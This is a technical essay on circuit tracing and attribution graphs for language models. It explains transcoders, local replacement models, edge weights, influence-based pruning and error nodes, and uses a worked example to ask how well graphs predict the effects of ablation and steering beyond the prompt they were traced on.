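# Do attribution graphs predict the effects of interventions beyond the prompts they were traced on?

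## What circuit tracing is and what it would have to predict

Circuit tracing is a technique for explaining a single output of a language model. A researcher takes one prompt and the word the model produced next, and computes a graph of the internal steps that led from the prompt to that word. Many nodes stand for things a person can recognise (the city of Dallas, the idea of a capital), and each edge shows how strongly one node raised or lowered another. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the method in its current form in March 2025, and other groups have since applied it to openly available models. It is part of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out which computations a trained neural network performs internally.

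If a representation of Texas led the model to answer "Austin", then suppressing that representation should make "Austin" less likely. If the graph has captured something about the model that holds beyond that one prompt, the same suppression should have a similar effect when the question is reworded. The method doesn't guarantee either result, so both need to be tested with experiments on the model itself.

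### Residual stream, features and transcoders

Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, for each one. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, each with two parts, attention and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). At each token position, attention computes a set of weights, called the attention pattern, that determines how much information to copy from each earlier position. The MLP processes the vector at each position separately, using many simple nonlinear units called neurons. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score, or logit, for every possible next token.

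The attention and MLP parts of each layer add their outputs to the token's vector rather than overwriting it. At any depth, the vector is therefore the sum of the token's initial embedding and the outputs of all earlier attention and MLP layers. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. It makes tracing possible because they can work out how much of a late layer's input came from each earlier component.

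A typical neuron responds to many unrelated concepts, which makes neurons poor components to trace. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews the main proposed explanation, superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so their directions overlap. Interpretability researchers therefore train a second, much wider network to re-express the model's activity in terms of features, learned units that are active on few inputs and often correspond to a recognisable concept. They label each feature by looking at the texts on which it is most active.

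The best-known network of this sort is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), which takes the activity at one point in the model and reconstructs that same activity from a handful of active features. An SAE describes a representation, but tracing requires knowing how an MLP turned one representation into the next. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) explains why this is hard to work out from SAE features. Each feature usually combines many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, so following one feature through an MLP to a later feature could mean tracking an infeasible number of neurons. A researcher can still measure the connection on a particular input, but the measurement holds only for that input. For example, if a feature for Polish surnames activates a later feature on one sentence, the measurement doesn't show whether English surnames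 would also activate the later feature, or whether it is inactive on some other sentences where the Polish feature is active.

Their remedy was the transcoder, a sparse network trained to predict an MLP layer's output from its input, so that it can stand in for the layer's computation. Each feature has one vector that determines how active it becomes and another that it adds to the residual stream in proportion to that activity. The direct effect of an early feature on a later one at the same token is therefore the early feature's activity on that prompt multiplied by a connection strength that depends only on the trained weights and is the same for every prompt. Effects that travel from one token to another can't be separated this way, because they also depend on the attention pattern, which changes with the prompt.

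Transcoder features seemed no harder to interpret than SAE features. Dunefsky and colleagues inspected 50 random features of each kind from a 410-million-parameter model, without knowing which kind they were looking at, and found a clear pattern in 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the SAE features.

### From a replacement model to a graph

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, built Anthropic's version on a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), whose features read at one layer and write to that layer and all later ones. This makes the chains shorter. On a prompt that pairs Zagreb with Croatia and leaves Copenhagen's partner blank, ordinary per-layer transcoders gave a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features, which the CLT collapsed into first-layer features. However, the CLT's causal structure differs from the original model's. If the original model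 does keep refreshing "Copenhagen" layer after layer, the CLT graph doesn't show it.

Replacing all the MLP layers with the CLT produces a replacement model. For an 18-layer research model, the replacement built with the largest CLT had the same top next token as the original on half of the test prompts. The test excluded easy cases by using only prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence. Matching on half the prompts is a lot for such a drastic substitution, but it is far too low a rate for using the replacement model to explain a particular answer.

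So for each prompt, researchers build a local replacement model. They run the original model once, hold its attention patterns and normalisation factors at the values from that run, and add back at every layer whatever the transcoder failed to reconstruct. These corrections make the activations and outputs match the original exactly, so the match is no evidence that the two models work alike inside. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point and drifts away from it elsewhere. They use the term mechanistic faithfulness for how similarly the replacement and the original respond to the same perturbation.

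The attribution graph represents the local replacement model. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the candidate outputs and the leftover corrections (shown as error nodes). Its edges are direct linear effects. The full graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt, so an algorithm prunes it, typically cutting the number of nodes by a factor of ten while reducing the behaviour explained by about 20%. Hundreds of nodes often remain, so a researcher groups features that play similar roles into supernodes by hand. For example, in a prompt whose answer is the acronym DAG, three features respond to the word "Digital" in different spellings and contexts. The researcher groups them into one supernode because only the word's first letter matters in that prompt.

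The standard illustration comes from the companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025). Claude 3.5 Haiku was given a sentence asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered "Austin". In the simplified graph, "Dallas" features excite "Texas" features, "capital" features excite features that promote naming a capital, and both routes lead to features that promote the word "Austin". The graph also has a direct connection from "Dallas" to "Austin" that skips Texas.

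All of this describes the replacement model, so the graph is only a hypothesis about Claude until it is tested. Researchers test it by running the original model on the prompt again and changing a feature's activation during the run. Setting the activation to zero is called ablation, and scaling it up, down or to a negative value is called steering. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened, the features for naming a capital barely changed, and the model gave the capitals of other states. When they replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features, taken from the graph of a similar question about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

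### How the method developed

Dunefsky and colleagues had already computed transcoder circuits for single prompts in 2024. They trained transcoders for models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, but did their detailed circuit analysis on GPT2-small, which has about 120 million. In a parallel line of work, *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) looked for the subnetworks of SAE features behind a given behaviour. Earlier methods of that kind began with a task, a dataset of examples and a measure of performance. Circuit tracing needs only one prompt, which made it far more convenient but also created the problem of generalisation in its present form, because an attribution graph, unlike a circuit derived from a dataset, reflects no variation across examples.

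Anthropic published its two papers together on 27 March 2025. Two months later, participants in the company's fellowship programme, working with Decode Research, released a public library and a web interface that lets anyone trace a prompt (Anthropic, *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025). The first demonstrations used two small open models, Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b. By November, Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues reported support for models of up to 14 billion parameters (*circuit-tracer*, 2025), and later versions of the package cover Gemma-3 models of up to 27 billion. Once the transcoders exist, tracing is fast. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), which applies the method to Qwen-3 models, reports that a graph takes seconds for the smallest model and a minute or two for the 14-billion-parameter one.

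*Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends the method to a Gemma model that handles images as well as text, and *DifFRACT* (2026) extends it to diffusion models, which generate images from noise. Neuronpedia, the site that hosts the public interface, now also offers graphs that trace attention. Most open transcoders are per-layer, so results from open models often use somewhat different replacement models from those used for Claude.

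### A quarter of the prompts

Lindsey and colleagues estimated informally that their graphs gave "satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts we've tried", though they said the share was hard to quantify. They describe the published cases as successes, existence proofs and a biased sample. Even in their successful study of rhyming poems, they found features for a planned rhyme word in only about half of the poems they examined.

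The well-known interventions, including Texas to California, come from prompts whose graphs a person could already read, so a high success rate on them may tell us little about a prompt drawn at random. Ameisen and colleagues also chose case studies in which attention patterns were not central to the computation, which favors their graphs because the graphs omit how those patterns arise. However, Lindsey and colleagues fixed their feature labels and groupings before they measured any intervention, and they tried not to run validation experiments until they had chosen their cases, so the predictions could have failed, and most did not.

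The quarter is best taken as a warning about the case studies, not as an estimate of accuracy, because it measures how often the people looking at a graph were satisfied with it rather than how often its predictions were correct. A tangled graph with unlabelled nodes might still rank the effects of ablations well, and one that is easy to interpret might be wrong about the original model.

### What counts as a correct forecast

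Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on a six-level scale. The lowest claim is that a feature is present in a representation. A claim near the top is that the feature explains the network's computation, which they require researchers to test by intervening and measuring how behaviour changes. Attribution graphs are meant to support claims at the top of the scale.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) defines this requirement precisely. It defines whether an attribution (any assignment of scores to the inputs or parts of a computation) is faithful with respect to a model, a family of interventions and a tolerance. To test this, one uses the scores to predict how an intervention will change the output, without running the altered model, and then runs the altered model to measure the actual change. The attribution is faithful if the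 predicted and measured changes differ by no more than the tolerance. Madsen and colleagues work at Guide Labs, which trains models to be interpretable from the start, and they argue that tools applied after training carry no guarantee of this kind, but one can use the definition without accepting that argument.

They add that interventions are valid only if they keep the model in states that its training has covered. For a concept, this means values within its normal range. Circuit tracing often violates this condition. A transcoder feature is never negative, yet Ameisen and colleagues commonly suppress features by setting them to the negative of their original value, or to a larger negative multiple, because setting them to zero often changes the output too little. The success or failure of such strong steering may not carry over to a gentler edit.

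For attribution graphs, the definition of faithfulness must also specify the set of inputs, since each graph is traced on one prompt. Calling a graph "faithful" without all of these qualifications is close to meaningless, because the same graph can correctly predict the effects of ablating single features on its own prompt but fail to predict the effects of steering groups of features on another.

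Forecasts can reach over three ranges:

- Nearby features on the traced prompt. Suppress "Dallas" and look at "Texas" a layer or two later. With attention held fixed, an experiment on a direct connection comes close to repeating the arithmetic that produced the edge, so agreement here is weak evidence.
- Distant layers and the output on the traced prompt. Suppress "Dallas" and look at the probability of "Austin". The forecast now depends on a chain of knock-on effects, any of which may be absent from the original model. Ameisen and colleagues found reasonably good predictions a few layers downstream of a change and much worse ones many layers downstream.
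- Other prompts. Suppress the same features when the question is about Houston, or comes in French, or sits inside a longer document.

At each range, a forecast can concern the sign of an effect (does "Austin" become less likely?), the ranking of effects (does suppressing "Texas" reduce the probability of "Austin" more than suppressing some other feature does?) or the size of an effect (how much does the probability change?). Accurate sizes also give the correct signs and rankings, at least when the effects are large compared with the error, but correct signs and rankings don't determine the sizes. A ranking by strength alone can be perfect even if every predicted sign is wrong. Most case studies check signs for groups of features, at whichever layer shows the largest effect. Ameisen and colleagues set a much higher ideal, which is to predict accurately how perturbing any feature at any layer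 affects any other feature.

Strictly, a graph contains no prediction about prompts other than the one it was traced on. A new prompt has its own active features, attention patterns and reconstruction errors, so extending the graph to it requires an assumption. One might assume, for instance, that the same features will be active again, or that a connection that mattered once will matter wherever both the nodes it links are active. Ameisen and colleagues describe their graphs as only "locally valid", and Lindsey and colleagues suspect that similar mechanisms operate beyond their examples but say they cannot guarantee it. Checking whether the same features reappear can miss shared mechanisms, because transcoders tend to split one concept into several narrow features. Two prompts can therefore share a mechanism while their graphs share few nodes, so Lindsey and colleagues regard the generalisation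 they can see as a lower bound.

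## How an attribution graph is computed and read as a forecast

An attribution graph combines trained weights, which are the same on every prompt, with values recorded when the model runs once on the traced prompt. Researchers train the transcoder once, before tracing any prompts.

### The transcoder and its training loss

At layer ℓ, the encoder of a cross-layer transcoder takes the residual stream x_ℓ and computes the activations of that layer's features:

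a_ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc,ℓ x_ℓ)

Each row of the matrix W_enc,ℓ is one feature's encoder vector. Its product with the residual stream is the feature's preactivation, a score that is high when the stream points in the direction the feature detects. JumpReLU sets every score below a threshold to zero and leaves higher scores unchanged. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues explain in *Jumping Ahead* (2024) that a feature's score is often slightly positive even when the feature is absent. The simpler ReLU function, which zeroes only negative scores, would keep these false positives, and shifting all scores downward to exclude them would understate the genuine activations. A threshold avoids both problems but makes the activation jump from zero to the threshold, so a feature with a threshold of 1 can have an activation of 0 or 1.1 but never 0.5.

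The decoder reconstructs the MLP output at layer ℓ by adding up what the features of that layer and all earlier layers write to it:

ŷ_ℓ = W_dec,1→ℓ a_1 + W_dec,2→ℓ a_2 + … + W_dec,ℓ→ℓ a_ℓ

A feature therefore has one encoder vector but a separate decoder vector for every layer it writes to. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026), an open-source library for training CLTs, uses the same equations but adds a constant bias to each.

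Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to minimise the sum of two penalties:

L = Σ_ℓ ‖ŷ_ℓ − y_ℓ‖² + λ Σ_i tanh(c · ‖W_dec,i‖ · a_i)

The squared term measures the gap between the reconstruction ŷ_ℓ and the real MLP output y_ℓ. The tanh term penalises activity in all features i across all layers. ‖W_dec,i‖ is the norm of a feature's concatenated decoder vectors, and λ and c are constants that researchers choose. Since tanh levels off at 1, a very active feature adds little more to the penalty than a moderately active one, so the penalty mainly limits how many features are active. The largest CLT that Ameisen and colleagues trained for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, of which 235 are active on an average token.

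This loss rewards the CLT for matching MLP outputs on the inputs that ordinary text produces, and has no term for interventions. A CLT could match those outputs perfectly and still differ from the MLP on unusual inputs. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge this, but hope that varied training text and the requirement to match every layer, rather than only the final output, make it less likely. But an intervention pushes the model into states that ordinary text may never produce, and such a difference would show up there.

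### Freezing the model around one prompt

The local replacement model holds attention patterns and normalisation factors fixed so that the effect of one feature on another is linear. Halving a feature's activation then halves its effect, so a single number can describe the connection. If the patterns and factors could vary, the effect would not be linear, because attention turns its scores into weights with a nonlinear function, softmax, and normalisation divides the residual stream by a measure of its own size.

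An attention head with frozen attention weights still moves information linearly, by multiplying the vector at an earlier position by a fixed matrix and adding the result at a later position. The graph can include this transfer, but not the reasons the head attended where it did.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* describes a further step in which the software treats the activations of all other features as constants when it calculates how one feature affects another. The result therefore leaves out any effect that passes through a third feature. Hanna and colleagues call what remains the direct effect, as opposed to the total effect over all routes.

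The reconstruction errors are constants too, so error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones. An intervention in the original model would usually change these errors, because it changes the input to later MLPs.

### Edge weights

The weight of the edge from a source feature s to a target feature t is

A_st = a_s · w_st

where a_s is the source's activation on the traced prompt and w_st is the amount by which one unit of that activation raises the target's preactivation. The second factor is itself a product of three things:

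w_st = (decoder vector of s) · J · (encoder vector of t)

For a CLT, this product is summed over all the layers that s writes to before t reads. J is the frozen Jacobian, a matrix of derivatives that gives the change in the residual stream at the target's layer and position for a small change at the source's. It adds up the effects along every route between the two places. At each step along a route, the information either stays unchanged in the residual stream or passes through an attention head, which multiplies it by the recorded attention weight and the head's matrix. In the prompt with the answer DAG, for example, the "Digital" features affect features at the final position that promote a word beginning with D. Those edges must pass through attention heads because the two groups of features are at different tokens.

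The same formula covers the other kinds of node. For an input token or an error node, the node's vector replaces the activation and decoder. For an output token, the encoder is replaced by the vector that converts the residual stream into that token's logit, minus the average of these vectors over the vocabulary. Subtracting the average makes sense because raising every logit equally changes no probabilities.

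With everything else frozen, a feature's preactivation is exactly the sum of its incoming edges plus any encoder bias. If a feature has no bias and incoming edges of 3 and 0.5, its preactivation is 3.5, and removing the source of the larger edge would lower it to 0.5, provided the other source stays the same. Each edge is therefore a signed forecast of a local effect, in the units of the target's score. The forecast is exact for the local replacement model. A CLT edge includes what the source writes to all the layers between it and the target, so intervening at a single layer of the original model tests only part of the edge.

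One backward pass through the model gives all the edges into one target, and software repeats this for each target. Long prompts have too many active features for that to be practical. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* therefore traces at most the 7,500 most influential features, and enough output tokens to cover 95% of the probability, up to ten tokens.

Forecasting the model's answer requires following chains of edges. The usual method multiplies the change in the source by the weight w at each step along a path, then adds up the results for all paths. The edge weights A can't be used here, because each already contains an activation. Indirect paths can matter a great deal. In one task in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Qwen-3 models had to continue a sentence about someone who handles financial records, where the correct next word was "an" because "accountant" would follow. Ablating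 the features for the planned word made the correct article less likely. When the researchers froze all the other features, so that only direct effects remained, the same ablations had a much smaller effect.

Multiplying along a path assumes that every feature on it stays active throughout the intervention. If one falls below its threshold, the product is wrong even for the local replacement model.

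### Influence and pruning

A full graph has far too many paths to inspect, so researchers need a way to rank nodes. Dunefsky and colleagues worked backwards from a target and kept only the strongest contributors at each step. Ameisen and colleagues instead score each node over all its paths to the output. They replace every edge weight with its absolute value and then divide the edges into each node by their sum, so that they add up to 1. If A is the resulting matrix, with one row for each target and one column for each source, the influence matrix is

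B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. The entries of A are the strengths of single edges, those of A² the strengths of two-edge paths, and so on. The series comes to an end because edges run only from earlier layers to later ones, so no path can loop. Each entry of B is thus the total strength of all paths between two nodes. A node's influence on the output is the average of its entries for the candidate output tokens, weighted by their probabilities.

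Taking absolute values removes the distinction between exciting and inhibiting, but it can be useful. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025), which builds graphs of generated sentences rather than features, reports that when its graphs kept negative weights, signs flipped repeatedly along chains and the influence of key sentences cancelled out. Without the division by the sum, some values exploded.

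Although cancellation is unhelpful when ranking features by importance, it can correctly predict the effect of an intervention. If a feature raises an answer's logit by one path and lowers it equally by another, ablating the feature may leave the logit unchanged, however strong both paths are. An influence score doesn't show this, or whether the ablation would make the answer more or less likely. It also doesn't give the size of the change in logits, because the division removes the units. The score gives only an unsigned ranking, in which ablating high-influence features should change the output more than ablating low-influence ones. Ameisen and colleagues found this to be broadly true on traced prompts.

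They also use influence to prune the graph. The algorithm sorts the nodes by influence and keeps the top ones until they account for 80% of the total. It then scores each remaining edge by its normalised weight times the influence of its target, and keeps the top edges until they account for 98% of the total score. These cut-offs typically reduce the number of nodes tenfold while losing 20% of the explained behaviour (measured by a completeness score), and they leave about one edge in 500. The researchers chose both cut-offs by hand to make graphs readable. For one acronym prompt, a node cut-off of 95% left 236 nodes, 80% left 55 and 70% left 27. For image generators, *DifFRACT* reports a median of about 10,000 nodes for a single target, which it reduces to 900–1,000 by merging copies of the same feature at different positions.

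In a pruned graph, a feature's incoming edges no longer add up to its preactivation. This makes it harder to forecast whether the feature will stay active after an intervention, because many weak inputs that the algorithm removed may together keep it above its threshold.

### A worked example

An invented example graph has two features, A and B (unrelated to the matrices of the same names), an error node and one output. Feature A has an activation of 2 and a weight of 1.5 to B, so the edge from A to B is 3. The error node adds 0.5, which makes B's preactivation 3.5. This exceeds B's threshold of 1, so B's activation is also 3.5. B's weight to the output is 0.8, and A's direct weight to the output is 0.2. The output's logit receives 2.8 from B and 0.4 from A, for a total of 3.2.

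Suppose a researcher ablates A. Multiplying along each path gives A a contribution of 2 × 1.5 × 0.8 = 2.4 through B and 2 × 0.2 = 0.4 directly, so the forecast is a drop of 2.8 in the output. This calculation leaves B active at 0.5, but that is below B's threshold, so B switches off completely. The output loses B's entire contribution of 2.8 as well as A's direct contribution of 0.4, a drop of 3.2.

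Suppose the researcher sets A to −2 instead, as circuit-tracing experiments often do. A now changes by 4 rather than 2, so the drop predicted by the path products doubles to 5.6. With the threshold, B's preactivation falls to −2.5, but its activation stops at zero, and the output falls by 3.6, to −0.4. The path products therefore overestimate the effect of this stronger intervention by more than half, whereas they underestimate the effect of ablation by an eighth.

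The two calculations agree for smaller interventions. Halving A lowers the output by 1.4 in both, and they agree until A falls to a third of its original value, where B's preactivation reaches 1.

On another prompt, the transcoder might fit less well, and the error node might contribute 1.5 to B instead of 0.5. A's activation and all the weights are the same, but B is active at 4.5 and the output receives 4.0. Ablating A leaves B at 1.5, still above its threshold, and the output drops by 2.8.

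| Error input to B | Intervention | Drop from path products | Drop with B's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | A set to 0 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| 0.5 | A set to −2 | 5.6 | 3.6 |
| 1.5 | A set to 0 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| 1.5 | A set to −2 | 5.6 | 4.4 |

A researcher who had measured the drop of 3.2 on the first prompt directly, without using a graph, would still have been wrong about the second prompt.

The influence scores on the first prompt are 0.875 for A, 0.875 for B and 0.125 for the error node. The error node has the lowest score, yet a change in its input determines whether ablating A lowers the output by 3.2 or 2.8. The scores are also unsigned. If A's direct weight to the output were −1.2 rather than 0.2, its two paths would cancel and the path products would forecast no change from ablating it (0.4 with the threshold), but its influence score would rise to 0.92.

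### How often thresholds matter in trained networks

Accounting for B's threshold means rerunning the local replacement model with the changed activation instead of reading the effect off the graph. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) measured how much a similar correction matters in small open models with 70 and 160 million parameters, using SAEs instead of transcoders. Li ablated one feature at one layer and forecast the activations of all the features at the next. Most of the SAEs had a TopK rule, which keeps only the highest-scoring features at each token (16 of 32,768, for instance) and sets the rest to zero. The standard forecast assumes that the same features stay active. Li's alternative adds the predicted change to every feature's score and then reapplies the rule.

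Ablating one feature changed which features were active at the next layer in 74% to 89% of cases, depending on the pair of SAEs. When it did, the features that switched on or off accounted for most of the change in activations. On the main pair, the standard forecast had a median error of 0.739, on a scale where 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than predicting no change. Applying the rule again cut that error to 0.121. When Li reduced a feature by only a tenth, both errors were below 0.02.

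The activation rule greatly affects the error. On a pair of SAEs that used plain ReLU, in which features fade in and out smoothly, the standard forecast's error was only 0.075. Li did not test JumpReLU. Its activations jump as TopK's do, but each feature has its own fixed threshold, so whether it is active doesn't depend on how it ranks against the others. Its errors may therefore well lie between those for TopK and ReLU.

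The corrected forecast predicted the features better but the model's answer worse. Li inserted the predicted activations back into the model and measured its preference for the verb form that agreed with the subject. The corrected forecast had an average error of 0.285 logits, against 0.146 for the standard one and 0.237 for predicting no change. When features switch on or off, the SAE's reconstruction changes by more than the model's own activity does, and a change in the reconstruction error cancels the excess. Li's test held that error fixed, as a local replacement model does. In the worked example, 3.2 is therefore correct for the local replacement model, but the original model's value might still be closer to 2.8.

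The correction also helped less when Li ablated several features together, as circuit-tracing experiments do with supernodes. When Li ablated all 16 active features at once on the main pair, the corrected forecast was slightly worse than the standard one. Rerunning the relevant part of the model was faster than building or correcting a forecast for the numbers of interventions Li timed on a data-centre chip. So the main reason to forecast an intervention from a graph is to test the explanation, since anyone who only wants to know the effect of one ablation can run it.

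### The comparison with a Taylor expansion

Attribution patching estimates how replacing an activation changes a model's output. It multiplies the change in the activation by the slope of the output. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) analyses this estimate as a first-order Taylor expansion, which uses only a function's value and slope at one point. For a change δ, the leading part of the error depends on δᵀHδ, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the output. This term reflects how much the output curves in the direction of the change. If the change doubles, the forecast doubles but this part of the error quadruples.

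Path products have the same form, a change multiplied by slopes, with the traced prompt as the point of expansion, so their forecasts may be inaccurate for large steps. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) tested first-order forecasts for SAE features. For steps scaled to a feature's largest observed activation, the forecast had the right sign in nearly all cases. For steps five times as large, the real effect differed from the forecast by more than half its size in most cases. Some circuit-tracing experiments also take large steps. In their acronym study, Ameisen and colleagues steered one feature to −5 times its original value, a step six times the size of its activation on that prompt, because steering it to −1 times that value had little effect.

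A Taylor expansion takes its slopes from the function itself, which guarantees accuracy for small enough changes. An attribution graph has no such guarantee because its slopes come from the local replacement model. The error nodes make that model's values match the original's on the traced prompt, but they are constants, so they don't correct its slopes. A transcoder might produce the right MLP output on a prompt and still be too sensitive to one input and not sensitive enough to another. Freezing attention also removes any effect that a feature has by changing where the model attends. Even a tiny intervention can therefore affect the original model differently than the graph implies.

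Adding a second-order correction for curvature wouldn't help with thresholds either. The local replacement model is exactly linear until some feature crosses its threshold, so the curvature in the worked example is zero and the forecast would stay at 2.8. Computing the nonlinearity exactly and approximating only the rest does work in such cases. *AtP* (2024) did this for attention in the original model. Its linear forecasts missed many important components whose attention weights were saturated, meaning that small changes in the scores hardly affected the weights. Recomputing the softmax exactly avoided this problem.

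A new prompt is a different point altogether, not just a larger step from the old one. Of the terms that make up an edge, these change with the prompt:

- The source feature's activation, a_s. If it is zero, the edge disappears.
- The attention weights inside J. Each head's own matrix stays the same, but the weights determine how much of the source's output reaches the target's position.
- The normalisation denominators inside J. The Qwen-3 transcoders in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* read the residual stream after normalisation, so this factor rescales even connections within a single token.
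- For an edge from an error node, the whole error vector, in both size and direction.

The encoder and decoder vectors are the same on every prompt, and researchers use their products, called virtual weights, to compare features across prompts. But an edge that is identical on two prompts can still lead to different forecasts, because the target's other inputs determine whether the target stays above its threshold. In the worked example, a change in those other inputs alone changed the effect of ablating A from 3.2 to 2.8.

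## Error nodes and the computation that features leave out

In the worked example, the error node had the lowest influence score, but its input determined how far the output fell when a researcher ablated A. That comparison used two prompts, each with its own fixed error. In a real model, the error can also change during an intervention on a single prompt, but an attribution graph doesn't represent that change.

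Errors exist because the sparsity penalty leaves a transcoder only a few active features to approximate each MLP output. Ameisen and colleagues add that their dictionaries (the sets of features available to a transcoder) are too small to include every concept the model might represent. They call what the features leave out "dark matter".

Each error node holds the computation that the features leave out at one layer and one token position, so a 20-token prompt in a 36-layer model has 720 error nodes before pruning.

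The outgoing edges of an error node are easy to compute because the error is a vector in the residual stream, which later features read. Incoming edges would have to show how the error depends on earlier features. Computing that exactly requires running the MLP and subtracting the transcoder's output, which brings back the hard-to-interpret neurons that the transcoder replaced. A researcher could use the slope of this difference to draw approximate edges into the error node, but nobody could label the node itself. Ameisen and colleagues draw no incoming edges, so their error nodes "pop out of nowhere".

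### What a fixed error leaves out of a forecast

Let T(x) be the transcoder's reconstruction of an MLP's output when the input is x, and e(x) the error. The true output is

MLP(x) = T(x) + e(x)

Suppose an intervention at an earlier layer changes the input from x to x + d. The original model's MLP then produces T(x + d) + e(x + d). The local replacement model holds the error at its old value and produces T(x + d) + e(x). Its forecast therefore misses

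e(x + d) − e(x)

The forecast is wrong by the amount the error changes, so a constant error cancels whatever its size, but even a small error can matter a lot if it changes quickly. For example, if the reconstruction is T(x) = x and the error is e(x) = 0.01·sin(1000x), the error never exceeds 0.01, so the reconstruction looks almost perfect over inputs from −1 to 1. But the slope of the error reaches 10, while the slope of T is 1. When x moves from 0 to 0.001, T changes by 0.001 and the error by about 0.0084, so the true output changes more than nine times as much as the forecast.

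With a large step, the same function causes little trouble. When x moves from 0 to 1, T changes by 1 and the error changes by less than 0.01. We can't assume a real transcoder's error stays that small, because researchers measure it on ordinary text. Steering a feature to −5 times its value may push the MLP's input far outside the inputs the transcoder was trained on, where e(x + d) could be much larger than any error they measured. The usual reconstruction figures therefore omit both the slope of the error, which affects the accuracy of small interventions, and its size on unfamiliar inputs, which affects the accuracy of large ones.

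In the example with features A and B, suppose the error arises at a layer between them, and ablating A raises the error's input to B from 0.5 to 2.0. This could happen if the original MLP has a backup route that A normally suppresses and that no transcoder feature represents. B's preactivation then falls from 3.5 to 2.0, rather than to 0.5. B stays above its threshold of 1 and contributes 0.8 × 2.0 = 1.6 to the output, so the output drops by 1.6, from 3.2 to 1.6. The local replacement model predicts a drop of 3.2, and the path products give 2.8.

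If ablating A lowered the error's input instead, nothing more would change, because B is already off at 0.5. If the input rose to 3.5, B wouldn't change, and the output would lose only A's direct contribution of 0.4. In experiments on small models, Li found a case of such compensation, in which a change in the reconstruction error cancelled part of the effect predicted from the features.

Error nodes may also carry part of the signal a researcher is trying to remove. If some information about the word "Digital" reaches later layers through error nodes, setting the "Digital" features to zero leaves that information in place. Ameisen and colleagues often have to set features to negative multiples of their original values before the output changes much, and they suspect this is because their interventions capture mechanisms incompletely.

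### How large the errors are

Ameisen and colleagues report a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5% for their 10-million-feature CLT, the largest they trained on the 18-layer research model, and 21.7% for the 30-million-feature CLT on Claude 3.5 Haiku. More recently, in *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained CLTs with about 1.2 million features for the open model Qwen3-8B. Their method leaves an average of 27.07% of the variance in MLP outputs unexplained across layers.

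Variance is a squared quantity, so this percentage understates the gap. With 27% of the variance missing, the typical error vector is about half as long (√0.27 ≈ 0.52) as the typical deviation of an MLP output from its average.

The size of the error also varies by layer. When Zhuo and colleagues gave all 36 layers the same number of active features, the unexplained variance was 5–12% in the first few layers, over 40% in layers 15 to 19, and under 4% in the last. Their method instead pools the features of all layers and keeps the 360 strongest for each token, which gives the middle layers more features. This reduced the unexplained variance in layers 15 to 19 by only 1.3 to 1.6 percentage points. Ameisen and colleagues find that abstract features are common in middle layers, so the intermediate steps that make a graph interesting may well be in the layers that transcoders reconstruct worst.

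Uncorrected errors compound from layer to layer, which helps explain why the research model's replacement model matched its top token on only half of the test prompts. Adding the errors back fixes this on the traced prompt. But these corrections were computed without the intervention, so they no longer fit once it begins, and predictions of its effects get worse with each layer they cross.

On some prompts, error nodes dominate the graph. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for malware, an Office macro that searches for passwords, in a prompt with some scrambled words and random capitalization. The model refused. In the graph, features related to refusal were active at the start of the model's turn, but nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace what had activated those features. They weren't surprised, because the prompt was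 so unlike the text they trained the CLT on.

A researcher might trace a plainly worded version of the request and find clear features for passwords and malware. On the scrambled version, the model might be using the same mechanism without the transcoder showing it, or it might be using a different one. The researcher can't tell which from the scrambled version's graph.

### What the replacement and completeness scores measure

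Researchers usually use two scores, each from 0 to 1, to report how much of a graph consists of errors. Both scores use the influence calculation described earlier.

Any path traced backwards from the output ends at either a prompt token or an error node. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that comes from prompt tokens along paths that run entirely through features.

The completeness score is more lenient. For each feature and for the output, it takes the fraction of incoming influence that doesn't come from error nodes. It then averages these fractions, giving more weight to nodes with more influence on the output. A feature gets a high fraction if little of its direct input comes from error nodes, even if errors dominate further back.

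In the A and B example, suppose all of A's input comes from tokens. The error node supplies one seventh of B's input, and B supplies 87.5% of the output's. The replacement score is then 0.875 and the completeness score about 0.95. These high scores stay the same whether ablating A leaves the error at 0.5 or raises it to 2.0, but in the second case the true effect is half of what the local replacement model predicts. The scores come from a single run without an intervention, so they depend on e(x) but not on e(x + d). A low score doesn't imply a bad prediction either, because an error node that contributes the same amount whatever happens to the features lowers both scores without affecting the prediction.

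Ameisen and colleagues link to a representative graph for a prompt about interviews with patent examiners, which the model completes with "telephone". With the CLT, the graph has a replacement score of 0.61 and a completeness score of 0.80. With per-layer transcoders, completeness is almost the same at 0.78, but replacement is only 0.37.

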